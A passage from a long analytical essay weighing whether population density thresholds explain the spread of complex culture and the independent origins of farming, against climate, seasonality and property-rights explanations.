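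The shape of the scatter matters as well. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen, 2012) follows up a suggestion by the archaeologists Alexander Bentley and Michael O'Brien that the result may depend on the Gumbel distribution's long upper tail. With that distribution, cutting a group from 4,000 learners to 1,000 lowers the expected best result by about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with about 0.4 for an ordinary bell curve. Henrich tried one other distribution and got similar results, but its upper tail has much the same shape as the Gumbel's. A threshold would still exist with a bell curve, but losing three-quarters of the learners would put fewer skills at risk.

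### Do larger populations have more complex tools?

If population limits skill, larger societies should have more tools and more complex ones. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island societies around the time Europeans arrived. They scored each tool by its number of working parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one and a baited crab trap as 16. Islands with few people had fewer and simpler tools. Malekula had 13 types of tool, while Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues found a similar pattern among 40 groups of farmers and herders.

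Among foragers, the link between population and toolkits mostly disappears. Collard, Buchanan and colleagues (2013), in *Risk, mobility or population size?*, studied hunter-gatherers in western North America and found some evidence that toolkits were richer where food supplies were more likely to fail, presumably because specialised tools protect people against a bad season. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population against at least one other influence. Only two supported population, and both were of food producers. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) also concludes that the risk of food shortage predicts foragers' toolkits better than population density does.

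This is a problem for the threshold account, because everyone was a forager 45,000 years ago. Specialisation may also explain the positive results. Large farming societies tend to have specialists, such as smiths and carpenters, who can master difficult crafts because they practise them full-time. Neither of the two supportive studies controlled for this.

Kline and Boyd reasonably answer some of the null results by pointing out that people on a continent learn from neighbouring groups, so the size of one named group is a poor measure of how many people share its ideas. Islands are a better test because the sea limits contact. Still, Dwight Read argues in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* that neither the Tasmanian nor the Pacific data support Henrich's model. A better test would measure contact between forager groups directly.

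Laboratory experiments disagree too. *Complexity and technological evolution* cites experiments by Maxime Derex and colleagues in which group size affected whether people could maintain a simple or a complex technology. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), successive generations of volunteers built paper planes, and the smallest populations improved the most, even though their members had fewer people to copy. We can learn little from either result about a threshold of hundreds or thousands of learners.

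Even if population matters, it need not act through a threshold. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models the number of tools as growing with the square of population, or with its fourth power for tools that combine earlier ones. Joining two equal groups then gives them twice as many tools as they had separately, or eight times as many of the combined kind. In this model, contact makes a huge difference without the population having to reach a critical size.

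### A direct test with rock art

Walker, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density*, looked directly for a threshold. They treated rock art like an infectious disease that communities catch from one another and sometimes lose, for example when the people with the skill die. Below a critical population density, communities lose the practice faster than it spreads, and it dies out. Above that density, a community that loses the practice can pick it up again from its neighbours.

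The researchers divided the map into cells about 100 kilometres wide and time into steps of 25 years, and estimated the population of each cell from ancient climate and modern genes. They then compared the cells containing the first dated rock art at 119 sites with millions of cells that had none. The best-fitting population threshold for rock art was about 12 people per 100 square kilometres, with a 95 per cent range of 7 to 17. Only 6 of the 119 sites fell below it, compared with more than 40 per cent of the other cells. A threshold model also fitted the data better than one in which rock art increases in proportion to population.

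Walker and colleagues conclude that population density may have been necessary for a lasting tradition of rock art, but was not sufficient. Equatorial Africa had plenty of people by their estimates, but little or no rock art has been reported there, though researchers have searched the region less thoroughly.

This is the best evidence for a cultural threshold, but I would not put much weight on the number 12. The estimated threshold is 27 for Australia, 16 for France, Spain and Portugal together, and 5 for the rest of the world, where the threshold model did no better than the proportional one. The population estimates depend heavily on how well plants grew in each climate, so an apparent threshold in density could be a threshold in how rich the land was. The population estimates also look high, since the median cell without rock art has 15 people per 100 square kilometres, while 4 million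 foragers spread over the area Deevey treated as inhabited would average fewer than 5. And 12 is about 375 times the density that Powell and colleagues took as critical. Their figure is an average over a whole continent, including empty land, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

### Did complex culture start a new growth regime?

In *Growth Mode Jump Example*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson called the work of Powell and colleagues "a nice concrete model" of how an old growth mode can trigger a new one by reaching a particular level. It supplied a mechanism, which his own minimum scale effects had lacked. In the model, each group's skills tend to decay below a critical density, while above it, groups that copy one another improve faster than they forget.

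The mechanism gives a sharp threshold for a single skill, but it may not give one for culture as a whole. If skills differ widely in difficulty, a growing population passes their thresholds one at a time, and its culture gets richer gradually. For a whole set of skills to appear at once, they would have to be about equally hard or depend on one another. The new behaviour appears more suddenly in the European record than in the records of southern Asia and Australia, where it built up slowly.

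It is also doubtful that complex culture was a growth regime in the sense that farming and industry were. Hanson points out that people clearly got better at improving their technology, but their numbers did not clearly grow faster until farming began. His table has no new term around 45,000 years ago, although its early data are too sparse to show one.

That left him asking whether farmers needed a still higher density to exchange their innovations efficiently, or whether farming needed a certain stock of technology first. In Henrich's model the two are closely connected, because the number of people in contact limits how difficult a skill they can keep. If farming had an α/β one unit higher than the hardest forager skills, it would need 2.7 times as many learners. But no one has shown that growing grain is harder to learn than making a Fuegian arrow.

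The kind of technology also matters in Chu and Xu's model, where better ways of using crops bring farming closer but better hunting does not. The Upper Palaeolithic package contained both kinds of improvement: bows, nets and traps for catching animals, and grinding and pounding stones that people could also use on wild grain.

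## Were foragers numerous or increasing just before farming began?

If crowding led people to farm, the regions where farming began should have had unusually dense forager populations in the centuries beforehand, though not necessarily growing ones. In Chu and Xu's model, a forager population stops growing once it reaches the most its land can feed, so it may be most crowded when its size is steady. But a population in a rich, half-empty region can grow for a long time before anyone runs short of food. Most of the evidence is still about growth, because archaeologists can often tell whether a prehistoric population rose or fell, but rarely how large it was.

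### How do archaeologists estimate forager numbers?

Researchers usually estimate forager populations from radiocarbon dates. People burn wood and throw away bones, and a larger population leaves more of this waste for archaeologists to find and date. Researchers add up the dates from a region and read the resulting curve as a history of its population. Some also count the sites with dates from each century, so that one site with dozens of dates can't distort the result.

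Both measures can mislead. Charcoal and bone decay over time, so a population that stayed the same size would seem to have grown. Researchers can correct for this loss, but not all of them accept the correction. Archaeologists also dig some kinds of site more than others. And people can produce more waste without becoming more numerous, as Freeman, Hard and colleagues (2021) point out in *Radiocarbon data may support a Malthus-Boserup model of hunter-gatherer population expansion*.

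The curves are also coarse. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (2020), Tallavaara and Jørgensen note that growth rates estimated from archaeological evidence are orders of magnitude lower than those of recently observed foragers. They think the archaeological evidence cannot show changes that fast. A curve that rises slowly for a thousand years may therefore hide several booms and crashes.

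Burials provide a separate check on population growth, because a growing population has many children and young people make up more of its dead. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* reports that burials and radiocarbon dates show similar population trends in Europe. It also notes that the radiocarbon method normally gives every settlement the same weight, although foragers probably lived in smaller groups than the farmers who came after them.

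Genetic evidence shows that foragers became more numerous long before farming. In the DNA estimates that Powell and colleagues used, several regions reached the density of early Upper Palaeolithic Europe at least 40,000 years ago. That was nearly 30,000 years before the first farms, so we can infer little from it about the last thousand years before people grew crops.

Finally, researchers can work out how the density of recent foragers depends on climate and food, then apply that relationship to ancient climates. This estimates how many people per square kilometre a place could have supported, but the true number may have been much lower. *Constraining the population size estimates of the pre-Columbian Casarabe Culture of Amazonian Bolivia* (2025) shows how large the gap can be, though for farmers rather than foragers. Judging by its maize and firewood, the Casarabe's land could have supported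 up to 334,000 people. When the researchers simulated the growth of Casarabe settlements under 40 sets of assumptions, only eight consistently gave more than 100,000.

### What is Binford's packing threshold?

The best-known figure for forager crowding, 9.1 people per 100 square kilometres, comes from the archaeologist Lewis Binford's *Constructing Frames of Reference* (2001), which compared recent foragers around the world. His data cover 339 groups that ethnographers have described, and are available online from Truman State University.

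Texas Beyond History's *Populations and "Packing Thresholds"* explains how the figure applies to people who live mainly by hunting large animals and must move often to find enough game. At about 1.6 people per 100 square kilometres, large animals start to become scarce and hunting supplies less of the diet. At 9.1 people, which Binford called the packing threshold, neighbouring groups leave so little room that people can no longer solve the shortage by moving. They then have to get more food from the land they already use, and may turn to fish and shellfish, rely more on wild plants, or start to grow crops.

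At a density of 9.1 people per 100 square kilometres, each person has 11 square kilometres, and a band of 20 to 50 people has 220 to 550. This density is roughly twice the average for the world's 4 million foragers, so some places could easily have been above the threshold while the world as a whole was well below it.

Binford's figure comes from comparing different societies, not from tracking one as it grew more crowded. *Sustainable human population density in Western Europe between 560.000 and 360.000 years ago* describes his sample as geographically uneven but representative of the range of habitats. A more serious problem is that the cause could run the other way, since good fishing can let people live closer together. Freeman and colleagues find that, on equally productive land, Binford's foragers live at higher densities when plants and fish make up more of their diet, but either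 direction of causation would produce that pattern.

Probably nothing abrupt happens at 9.1, either. According to *The ecological and evolutionary energetics of hunter‐gatherer residential mobility*, the average distance foragers travel per move falls smoothly with the fourth root of density, so going from 1.6 people to 9.1 would shorten it by only about 35 per cent.

Any real threshold near 9.1 would apply to working the land harder, and farming is only one way to do that. Reaching it could at most be necessary for farming.

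Some density estimates assume the threshold, so they cannot be used to test it. Texas Beyond History puts the population of the lower Bosque River basin in central Texas at up to 214. Because the people there showed no sign of intensified fishing, plant gathering or gardening, the website assumes that their density never exceeded the threshold of 9.1 people per 100 square kilometres, and multiplies that figure by the basin's area.

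### Did population grow before farming in eastern North America?

People in eastern North America domesticated several plants without help from farmers elsewhere. The earliest known domesticated squash there, from Missouri, is about 5,025 years old. Sunflower followed in Tennessee about 4,840 years ago, and marshelder, which has oily seeds, in Illinois about 4,400 years ago. By 3,800 years ago, people at one site in Illinois had all three crops and a fourth, chenopod.

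In *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* (2016), Weitzel and Codding tested two explanations for why people in this region first domesticated plants. One is that people experimented with plants in times of plenty, in which case the population should have been low and steady. The other is that people had too little wild food for their numbers, which would fit a high and rising population. They collected 3,750 radiocarbon dates from the area around the seven sites with the earliest crops, fitted a smooth curve to them, and looked for periods when the curve was clearly rising or falling.

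The population grew between about 6,400 and 5,500 years ago. It roughly doubled between a low point 6,900 years ago and a peak 5,200 years ago. The number of occupied sites rose at about the same time, and the growth appears with or without the correction for lost material. Hanson's long-run world average for foragers is one doubling every 230,000 years, so one region could grow more than a hundred times as fast as that without the growth showing up in the world figures.

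This is good evidence that the population grew before domestication, but weaker evidence that the two were linked. Three-quarters of the dates are less than 2,812 years old, so fewer than 950 cover the previous 12,000 years. The population had also grown between 10,400 and 9,100 years ago, and no known crops followed. By these estimates, though, it was larger 5,200 years ago than ever before. But radiocarbon dates give only relative sizes, so we cannot tell whether the region had passed Binford's threshold or any other.

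Weitzel and Codding also did not show that food was short. They mention signs that people in the region were eating fewer deer and more fish, which might mean hunting had become less rewarding, but they say no one has yet worked out how this relates to domestication.

They do not think population always grew before domestication. They found no evidence of growth for northern China or for the lowlands of Central and South America, where they attribute shortages to changes in the food supply. This is consistent with Chu and Xu's model, in which thinner herds lower the density at which farming becomes worthwhile. But it makes the theory hard to refute with population evidence, because the theory can fit either growth or its absence. To test it, researchers need to know how hard people had to work for their food just before they began domesticating plants.

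### Were conditions improving in all the places where farming began?

Patrick Kavanagh, then at Colorado State University, and his colleagues looked for a pattern across 12 places where farming began independently, including the Middle East, Central America and the New Guinea Highlands. According to the university's summary, *On the origins of agriculture, researchers uncover new clues* (2018), they tested three hypotheses. Farming could have begun when conditions were improving and people lived more densely, or when conditions worsened and people needed new sources of food. The third possibility was that there is no general pattern because each place had its own reasons.

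The researchers predicted the population density of 220 recent forager societies from the productivity and stability of each society's environment, its distance from the coast, how far people travelled when they moved camp, and whether they owned land or other resources. These factors accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in density. They then combined this model with ancient climates to estimate how many foragers each part of the world could have supported between 21,000 and 4,000 years ago.

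In all 12 places, conditions were improving and potential density was rising when people began to domesticate plants or animals. These beginnings were thousands of years apart, so a single worldwide warming cannot easily explain the whole pattern. Kavanagh and colleagues conclude that farming began in good times. They suggest that good conditions let people experiment, and that larger communities shared and improved their ideas, much as Henrich's model of learning would predict.

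How impressive 12 out of 12 is depends on how common improvement was elsewhere. If conditions were improving in half of all places and periods, 12 independent cases would all show improvement less than once in 4,000 tries. If they were improving in nine-tenths, all 12 would show it 28 per cent of the time. The useful comparison is therefore with places that had equally good conditions but no farming.

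The estimates also show only that the climate became able to support more foragers, not that their population rose, so the improving conditions and the rising density are largely the same finding. (Whether climate caused both crowding and farming is a separate question.) Weitzel and Codding report that foragers in northern China were few and highly mobile before they domesticated millet, so the population there does not seem to have risen with the number the climate could support.

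Kavanagh's result also weakens the argument from eastern North America. Weitzel and Codding treated a growing population as evidence of scarcity and a steady one as evidence of plenty. But if times of plenty allow populations to grow, both explanations predict growth before farming.

### Did foragers start to farm while their numbers were falling?

In *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution*, Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi (2016) reject the idea that population growth pushed people into farming. They cite evidence from burials that the first farming in the Levant, on the eastern Mediterranean, followed almost 800 years of steady or declining population. In Europe and North America, they say, the decline before farming lasted even longer.

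We can learn little from Europe about how farming began, because migrants brought farming there from the Middle East. For North America, Bowles and Choi seem to contradict Weitzel and Codding, though part of the disagreement may be about when farming started. The radiocarbon curve rises before the first domesticated squash, then stays level for more than a thousand years until people had all four crops. Someone who dates farming from that later point would find a long period without growth before it, but no long decline.

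The Levant may have a similar explanation. Weitzel and Codding describe a long period there when a growing population hunted out the best game and turned to a wider range of foods. If growth slowed as food became harder to get, we would expect a steady population in the last 800 years. A steady population is therefore only weak evidence against crowding, though a declining one would be stronger evidence unless food was declining faster. Bowles and Choi accept that the burials do not rule out scarcity. They also mention that some of the earliest farming, at Abu Hureyra and Mureybet in Syria, took place where wild food was abundant and under comparatively little pressure.

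Their other main argument is that early farming did not save work. They compared 15 harvests of cereals grown with simple methods to the food five forager populations obtained. On average, an hour of farming produced only 63 per cent as many calories as an hour of foraging, including the time spent processing the food. Allowing for the risk of a bad harvest, or for the months farmers wait to eat, lowers the figure to a little under 60 per cent.

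But farming used far less land. One hectare of early European wheat could provide more than two-thirds of the calories for a family of five, while groups in a sample of recent foragers used 60 square kilometres for every five people. Bowles and Choi argue that land was plentiful when farming began, so people had no reason to work harder to use less of it.

Bowles and Choi's productivity figures are consistent with a density threshold, because farming is also worse than foraging in Chu and Xu's model while people are sparse. The foragers in Bowles and Choi's data, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Aché of Paraguay, may have been sparse. If returns diminish as they do in the worked example of Chu and Xu's model, a population about two and a half times as dense would close a gap of 63 to 100. Bowles and Choi also acknowledge that a little farming on the best land could have been more productive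 than gathering the least rewarding wild foods. We would need to know what foragers in the Levant got for an hour's work 12,000 years ago to settle the question.

A stronger objection is that mixed economies are less common than we would expect if people simply compared the returns from an extra hour of farming and an extra hour of foraging. Among 870 small societies that ethnographers described, mostly around the mid-twentieth century, 23 per cent got at most 15 per cent of their food from farming and another 23 per cent got at least 85 per cent. Only 21 per cent got between 35 and 65 per cent from farming. This suggests that something makes the mixture unstable, though by the twentieth century farmers had been displacing and absorbing foragers for thousands of years.

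### Could property rights have been the missing condition?

Bowles and Choi argue that farming needed private property. Foragers usually share large catches with the whole group. If the same rule applies to crops, a family that clears and weeds a field will lose much of the harvest to others. Among the !Kung of Botswana and the Batek of Malaysia, neighbours have claimed shares of the harvest from people who tried to farm.

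Their model has two kinds of people. Sharers divide food equally, but fight people they know to have refused to share. Owners defend what they have acquired and usually leave other people's possessions alone. Suppose two people each bring home food worth 1 unit, and the loser of a fight suffers harm worth 2 units. Sharers recognise owners 80 per cent of the time, and owners dispute someone else's possession 10 per cent of the time. With these invented numbers, the model gives the following average payoffs.

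| | Meeting a sharer | Meeting an owner |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a sharer | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Payoff to an owner | −0.13 | 0.80 |

Each person does best by following the majority. A lone owner among sharers gets into constant fights, and claiming ownership benefits a person only when about 72 per cent of the group already do it. Even if everyone started out as an owner, ownership could not last if they disputed possession more than 71 per cent of the time.

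Bowles and Choi think farming and property supported each other. It is easier to tell who owns a field or a store of grain than who owns a wild animal, so farmers have fewer disputes than hunters. Because it reduced conflict, farming could spread without producing more food per hour of work. They think property came before farming, among foragers who had settled where food was rich, concentrated and defensible. They note that early farming sites in the Levant have private stores and other signs of individual property but no clear signs of a ruling class.

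This account also has a threshold, but it is a proportion of the group, whatever the group's size. A band of 30 would need 22 owners, and a few people changing their minds could push it past the threshold more easily than they could a population of thousands. If Bowles and Choi are right, farming didn't have to wait for foragers to become numerous.

Density may still have mattered indirectly. Settled foragers with rich food supplies probably lived closer together than other foragers. Freeman and colleagues report that, in Binford's data, the groups with the highest densities for their environment are those that recognise ownership of territory. Crowding may have led people to claim territory, or secure territory may have let more people live there.

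Freeman (2016), in *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis for the Adoption of Farming*, gives population growth a larger role while agreeing that farming need not save work. As a population grows, its territory grows more slowly. For example, if 10 people use 5.6 square kilometres, 20 might use only 9.4. People therefore live in larger groups and quarrel more about food. Farming concentrates food in a smaller area, so individuals can control their own supply and keep the advantages of a large group, such as defence. Data on 61 small farming societies are consistent with this, but these societies already farmed, so the data cannot show why anyone started.

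### Why did some dense foragers never farm?

Australia is the hardest case for the view that population density was sufficient for farming to begin. *Holocene Demographic Changes and the Emergence of Complex Societies in Prehistoric Australia* (Williams, Ulm and colleagues, 2015) lists population estimates from earlier work by Williams, who assumed that 2,000 to 3,000 people settled the continent 50,000 years ago. Dividing the estimates by Australia's area gives these average densities.

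| Years ago | Estimated population | People per 100 square kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000–11,000 | 27,600 | 0.4 |
| 6,000–4,000 | 112,000 | 1.5 |
| 2,000–1,500 | 455,200 | 5.9 |
| 1,500–1,000 | 845,100 | 11.0 |
| 500–0 | 1,162,300 | 15.1 |

On these figures, Australia's average population density passed Binford's threshold within the last 1,500 years. That average includes large deserts, so the coasts and river valleys were probably well above the threshold. The totals depend heavily on how many people first arrived. Williams and colleagues give a range of half a million to 1.5 million for the late period, and the low end would average only 6.5 people per 100 square kilometres.

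Aboriginal Australians did much of what Binford would have predicted. They ate a wider range of foods, ground seeds and stayed longer in good places, and some lived in stone villages. Williams and colleagues think some groups even produced a little of their own food after about 6,000 years ago, until a less reliable climate set them back. But Australia remained a continent of foragers until Europeans arrived in the late eighteenth century.

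Bowles and Choi blame the lack of suitable property rights. They show that large areas where foragers lived could have grown wheat, millet, sorghum or sweet potatoes, and they reject the argument that Australia had no suitable wild species and could not get any from elsewhere. Their explanation depends heavily on whether they are right about the species, because land that suits a crop is of little use to people who don't have the crop.

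Australians may also have had too little time to take up farming before colonisation. In eastern North America, about 1,400 years passed between the population peak and the first full set of crops, and Australia may have become crowded only 1,500 years ago. So Australia is good evidence that crowding does not quickly lead to farming, but weaker evidence that it never would have.

Texas offers a closer comparison with the eastern United States. Freeman and colleagues found that radiocarbon dates from foragers in central Texas and on the coastal plain fit three successive waves of growth. Each wave began after the previous one had passed half its eventual size, when people would already have been competing for food. The last wave began about 3,300 years ago and more than tripled the population in both regions, but people there remained foragers. Further east, the population had only doubled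 before domestication.

In central Texas, they built more large earth ovens and cooked wild onions and other bulbs in bulk, while on the coast they relied more on seafood. *Should I stay or should I go* (Freeman, Anderies and colleagues, 2019) reports that people on the coastal plain had small cemeteries by 7,000 years ago, which archaeologists have taken as a sign that groups were claiming territory. Claiming territory was not enough to start farming either, although group territories are very different from privately owned fields.

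A single steady growth rate fits the Texan data about as well as waves do, and changes in climate could also have let more people live there. Either way, the population grew a great deal. Freeman and colleagues say that similar long-term growth in the number of radiocarbon dates is widespread in North and South America. Growth before domestication therefore does little to explain why some people there farmed and others did not.

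Foragers lived on prime farmland in California until Europeans came. Baumhoff (1981), in *The Carrying Capacity of Hunter-Gatherers*, concluded that northern Californians were about as numerous as their territory allowed, but that acorns, their staple food, could have fed more people. If he was right, they could be crowded without being short of acorns, and would have gained little by planting crops. The same density could then push people towards farming in one place but not in another, depending on what grew there, and Binford's single figure of 9.1 doesn't allow for that.

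## Did climate, not population, decide when farming began?

Crowding poorly explains which foragers took up farming, and it explains when they did so even less well. Foragers invented farming independently in at least seven places: the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa, north China, south China, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (Matranga, 2024) dates all seven inventions to between about 12,000 and 5,000 years ago. That is a short span compared with the time modern humans had already existed.

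People in different regions invented farming independently. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, point out that each region domesticated its own plants and that no foreign crops appear early on. Mexican maize reached eastern North America only about 2,000 years ago, long after people there had their own crops.

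Such close timing would be a strange coincidence if each region had to reach a critical density by itself. Suppose forager numbers everywhere doubled every 230,000 years, as in Hanson's table. A region that still had to grow by 10 per cent when another reached its critical density would then have started farming about 32,000 years later. For all seven regions to start within 7,000 years of one another, the last could have had only about 2 per cent left to grow when the first began. People had lived in the Americas for only a small fraction of the time they had lived in Africa, so there is no obvious reason for the regions to have neared their critical densities at the same time.

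Regional populations could grow much faster than the world average, as eastern North America's did. If forager numbers doubled every 10,000 years, the regions could have differed in population density by about 60 per cent and still have started farming within 7,000 years of one another. But growth that fast makes it hard to explain why no region had reached the necessary density long before.

A shared trigger would explain the timing more easily, and an obvious candidate is the end of the last ice age, about 11,600 years ago. Geologists call the warm period since then the Holocene, and the epoch before it, with its repeated ice ages, the Pleistocene.

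### Why would an ice age prevent farming?

Richerson and colleagues argue that farming was impossible during the last ice age and, in the long run, unavoidable after it.

Plants grew poorly in the ice age because large areas were very dry and the air contained about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 250 at the start of the Holocene. Over this range, plants grow less when there is less carbon dioxide. *The Origins of Agriculture as a Natural Experiment in Cultural Evolution*, a draft of the argument, suggests that ice-age seed yields may have been about two-thirds of Holocene yields.

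The climate was also unstable. Off the coast of California, sea temperatures swung by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, but by about 2°C in the Holocene. Many of these swings began and ended abruptly. In *Can Marshall plus Malthus explain the evolution of ancient societies?*, Bowles and Bogaard (2023) found that the gap between the warmest and coldest temperatures within each 100-year period averaged 2.15°C between 40,000 and 15,000 years ago and 0.84°C in the Holocene.

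Even today, bad weather can reduce a country's harvest by about a tenth. Richerson and colleagues think that floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade during the last ice age. Stored grain can get people through one lean season, but it helps much less against several bad years in a row. Foragers could switch to other plants, as Californian foragers did when they gathered less popular kinds of acorn after their favourites failed, but farmers who relied on one or two crops could not.

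Slower swings in climate were a problem too, because farming takes a long time to develop. People have to find a balanced diet with less meat, invent ways of processing seeds, and reorganise their work. At Jarmo, in what is now Iraq, it took about 4,000 years to go from foraging with little use of plants to village farming, and that was a fast case. In the ice age, the climate would have changed and the plants would have moved elsewhere before people made much progress.

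The Natufians, foragers of the eastern Mediterranean, provide some support for the climate explanation. They settled in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley during a warm spell that began about 14,500 years ago. They became more mobile again during the Younger Dryas, a return to near-glacial conditions that lasted from about 12,900 to 11,600 years ago. Their successors began to domesticate the same cereals after the climate warmed again.

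Once farming was possible, competition spread it, as the more numerous farmers pushed foragers out, bought their land or persuaded them to farm. Richerson and colleagues call this a "competitive ratchet". It worked at very different speeds, and in Australia and California it had not produced farming even after 11,000 years. A better climate therefore explains why nobody farmed earlier, but not why eastern North America started thousands of years after the Middle East.

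Richerson and colleagues cannot tell whether dryness, low carbon dioxide or unstable weather was the main obstacle to farming. Matranga objects that people had lived in Holocene-like climates near the equator for tens of thousands of years without inventing farming. Low carbon dioxide is a good answer to this objection, because the gas was as scarce at the equator as anywhere else. But it can't be the whole explanation, because carbon dioxide was still rising during the Younger Dryas, when the Natufians gave up settled life.

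### Does population grow too fast to explain the delay?

In 1977, the archaeologist Mark Cohen proposed that foragers slowly filled the world until shortages pushed them towards farming. Richerson and colleagues reply that people multiply much too quickly for filling the world to have taken so long. After about 1,250 years, 10,000 people increasing by 0.5 per cent a year would number 5 million, more than the usual estimate for the whole world just before farming began.

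Growth slows as land fills up, so Richerson and colleagues use the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the population, K is the most people the land can support, and r is the growth rate when food is plentiful. They measure population pressure by z = N/K, which is near 0 in empty country and 1 when growth stops. The time it takes for pressure to rise from z₀ to z is

t = (1/r) × [ln(z/(1 − z)) − ln(z₀/(1 − z₀))]

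With r at 1 per cent a year, a population that starts at 1 per cent of its limit reaches 99 per cent of it in about 920 years. If 10,000 people start out in an Old World that can support 100 million, they reach 99 per cent of the limit in about 1,400 years. Any one place goes from empty to crowded in less than 200 years as the wave of settlers passes through. An invention that doubles the number of people the land can support does not relieve the pressure for long, because the population reaches 99 per cent of the new limit in about 460 years.

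People had been making complex tools and art for some 30,000 years before anyone farmed, long enough to fill the land many times over. This is a strong objection to the idea that farming began late because forager populations needed time to grow. The objection holds even if the growth rate r was only a tenth as large, since filling the Old World would then take ten times as long, or about 14,000 years.

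But the objection does not rule out every kind of threshold. Foragers could have filled their land and then stayed just below the density at which farming becomes worthwhile, as can happen in Chu and Xu's model. A defender of the threshold account has to explain what held their numbers down and why that limit eased in so many places within a few thousand years.

Disease or violence could have kept populations small, but it is hard to see why either would have eased on several continents at once. Poor technology is a more plausible cause, but people had the basic tools for using plants at least 10,000 years before the Holocene, and foragers in separate regions had no reason to improve them at the same time. Climate affected all the regions together. But if climate kept the population below the threshold, then the end of the ice age, rather than the threshold, determined when farming began.

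A defender of the threshold account could also argue that the unstable climate repeatedly killed people off. That would have lowered average numbers, but a population would have needed only a few centuries of better weather to recover and become crowded again. For the account to work, people would have had to stay crowded long enough to develop farming.

Reports that populations were level or falling before the first farms are a problem for Cohen's view that population built up slowly. They are much less of a problem for Richerson and colleagues, who expect foragers to have been near their limit all along.

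### Could a bad climate have crowded people together?

In *The Transition to Agriculture*, Dow, Olewiler and Reed link farming in southwest Asia to a climate reversal. Dow and Reed, both economists, later included the idea in a book on prehistory, which Bowles and Bogaard review.

In this account, foragers did well in the warm, wet conditions before the Younger Dryas. Their numbers grew, and many settled down. When the climate turned cold and dry, many of their sites became uninhabitable, so people moved to the few places that still had reliable water. These refuges became crowded even if the region's total population was shrinking. With so many foragers on the same land, a group could get more food by having some people plant.

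In the worked example from Chu and Xu's model, a group that manages its territory like a single owner starts to farm at about 115 people. Suppose a region has ten such territories with 100 people each, so no one farms. The climate then ruins six of them, and a third of the people die. The 667 survivors crowd into the other four territories. Each now holds about 167 people, two-thirds more than before, so they begin to farm even though the region's population has fallen.

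This also explains how people could take up farming when it produced less food per hour than foraging. With 167 people, foraging yields an average of 0.77 units per person and farming 0.6. But if one person moves from foraging to farming, the remaining foragers each get more, and the group's total goes up. The argument works only if the group decides together how to divide its work, and Bowles and Bogaard think Dow and Reed do not adequately explain how a group of 100 or more would do that.

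Dow and Reed argue that people kept farming after the climate improved, even though they could spread out again, because they had learned from experience and domestication had improved their crops. In the example, if the 667 survivors spread back over all ten territories, there would be only 67 people in each. They would keep planting only if farming had become about a fifth more productive.

Bowles and Bogaard doubt that farming improved so quickly, and they think Dow and Reed date its start too early. Dow and Reed rely on a single site, Abu Hureyra in Syria, where researchers found seeds of apparent field weeds from the Younger Dryas. Later researchers suggested that people had gathered these plants for food, and some of the supposed weeds became rarer once farming was definitely under way. Many such plants also grow among untended wild cereals. With a newer method, researchers look for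 weeds that thrive in disturbed soil, and this evidence suggests that annual tillage in southwest Asia began only after about 8500 BC, over 1,000 years after the Younger Dryas ended.

The new dates are a serious problem for Dow and Reed's argument but don't quite settle the question. The excavators of Abu Hureyra did not publish enough detail for anyone to apply the newer method there, and people could have scattered seed on a small scale without tilling the ground every year. Bowles also has a stake in the debate, as one of the two economists behind the theory that farming had to wait for private property. Still, there is no convincing evidence that anyone farmed during the Younger Dryas.

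Richerson and colleagues also object that the ice age had about 15 similar reversals, and none of them led to farming. One possible reply, based on Dow and Reed's account, is that a reversal can crowd the refuges only if the population is already large, which takes a long period of good climate. On this view, regional population does matter, but only a climate reversal turns it into local crowding.

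It is less clear that the account works outside southwest Asia. Dow and colleagues claim in the published version of the model, *Climate reversals and the transition to agriculture* (2009), that it fits other places where farming began and places where it did not. But most of the later inventions of farming came without a climate reversal on the scale of the Younger Dryas. That period also may not have been so harsh everywhere. *Would North American Paleoindians have Noticed Younger Dryas Age Climate Changes?* notes that its reputation rests largely on ice from Greenland, where the changes were dramatic.

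### Did stronger seasons make people settle?

Matranga offers another climatic explanation, based on the difference between the seasons. At the peak of the ice age, 22,000 years ago, the tilt of the Earth's axis and the shape of its orbit kept that difference small. By 12,000 years ago, sunlight in the northern hemisphere varied more between summer and winter than it had for 50,000 years. Foragers who had plenty of food in one season and went hungry in another had good reason to store it, and they then had to stay near their stores. Once settled, people who already gathered and stored seeds were well placed to start planting them.

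In Matranga's model, a band has a hill and a valley. The hill provides 1 + σ units of food in July and 1 − σ in December, where σ is the strength of the seasons. The valley has nothing in July and 1 − σ + γ in December, where γ is the benefit of being able to move there. Nomads spend July on the hill and December in the valley. Settlers stay on the hill and store the summer surplus, so they eat 1 unit in each month. People dislike going hungry enough to accept less food overall if the supply is steady, and in the model they settle when

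σ > (γ + √(γ² + 4γ)) / 2

If γ is 0.2, the band settles once σ passes about 0.56. At that point, it would eat 1.56 units in July and 0.64 in December if it stayed nomadic. By settling, it gives up a tenth of a unit per month on average but avoids the winter shortage.

This is a threshold in seasonality, and population plays no part in it. If the land became twice as rich, it would support more people, but they would settle at the same value of σ. But Matranga accepts in a footnote that denser populations exchange more ideas and seeds and so are more likely to start farming.

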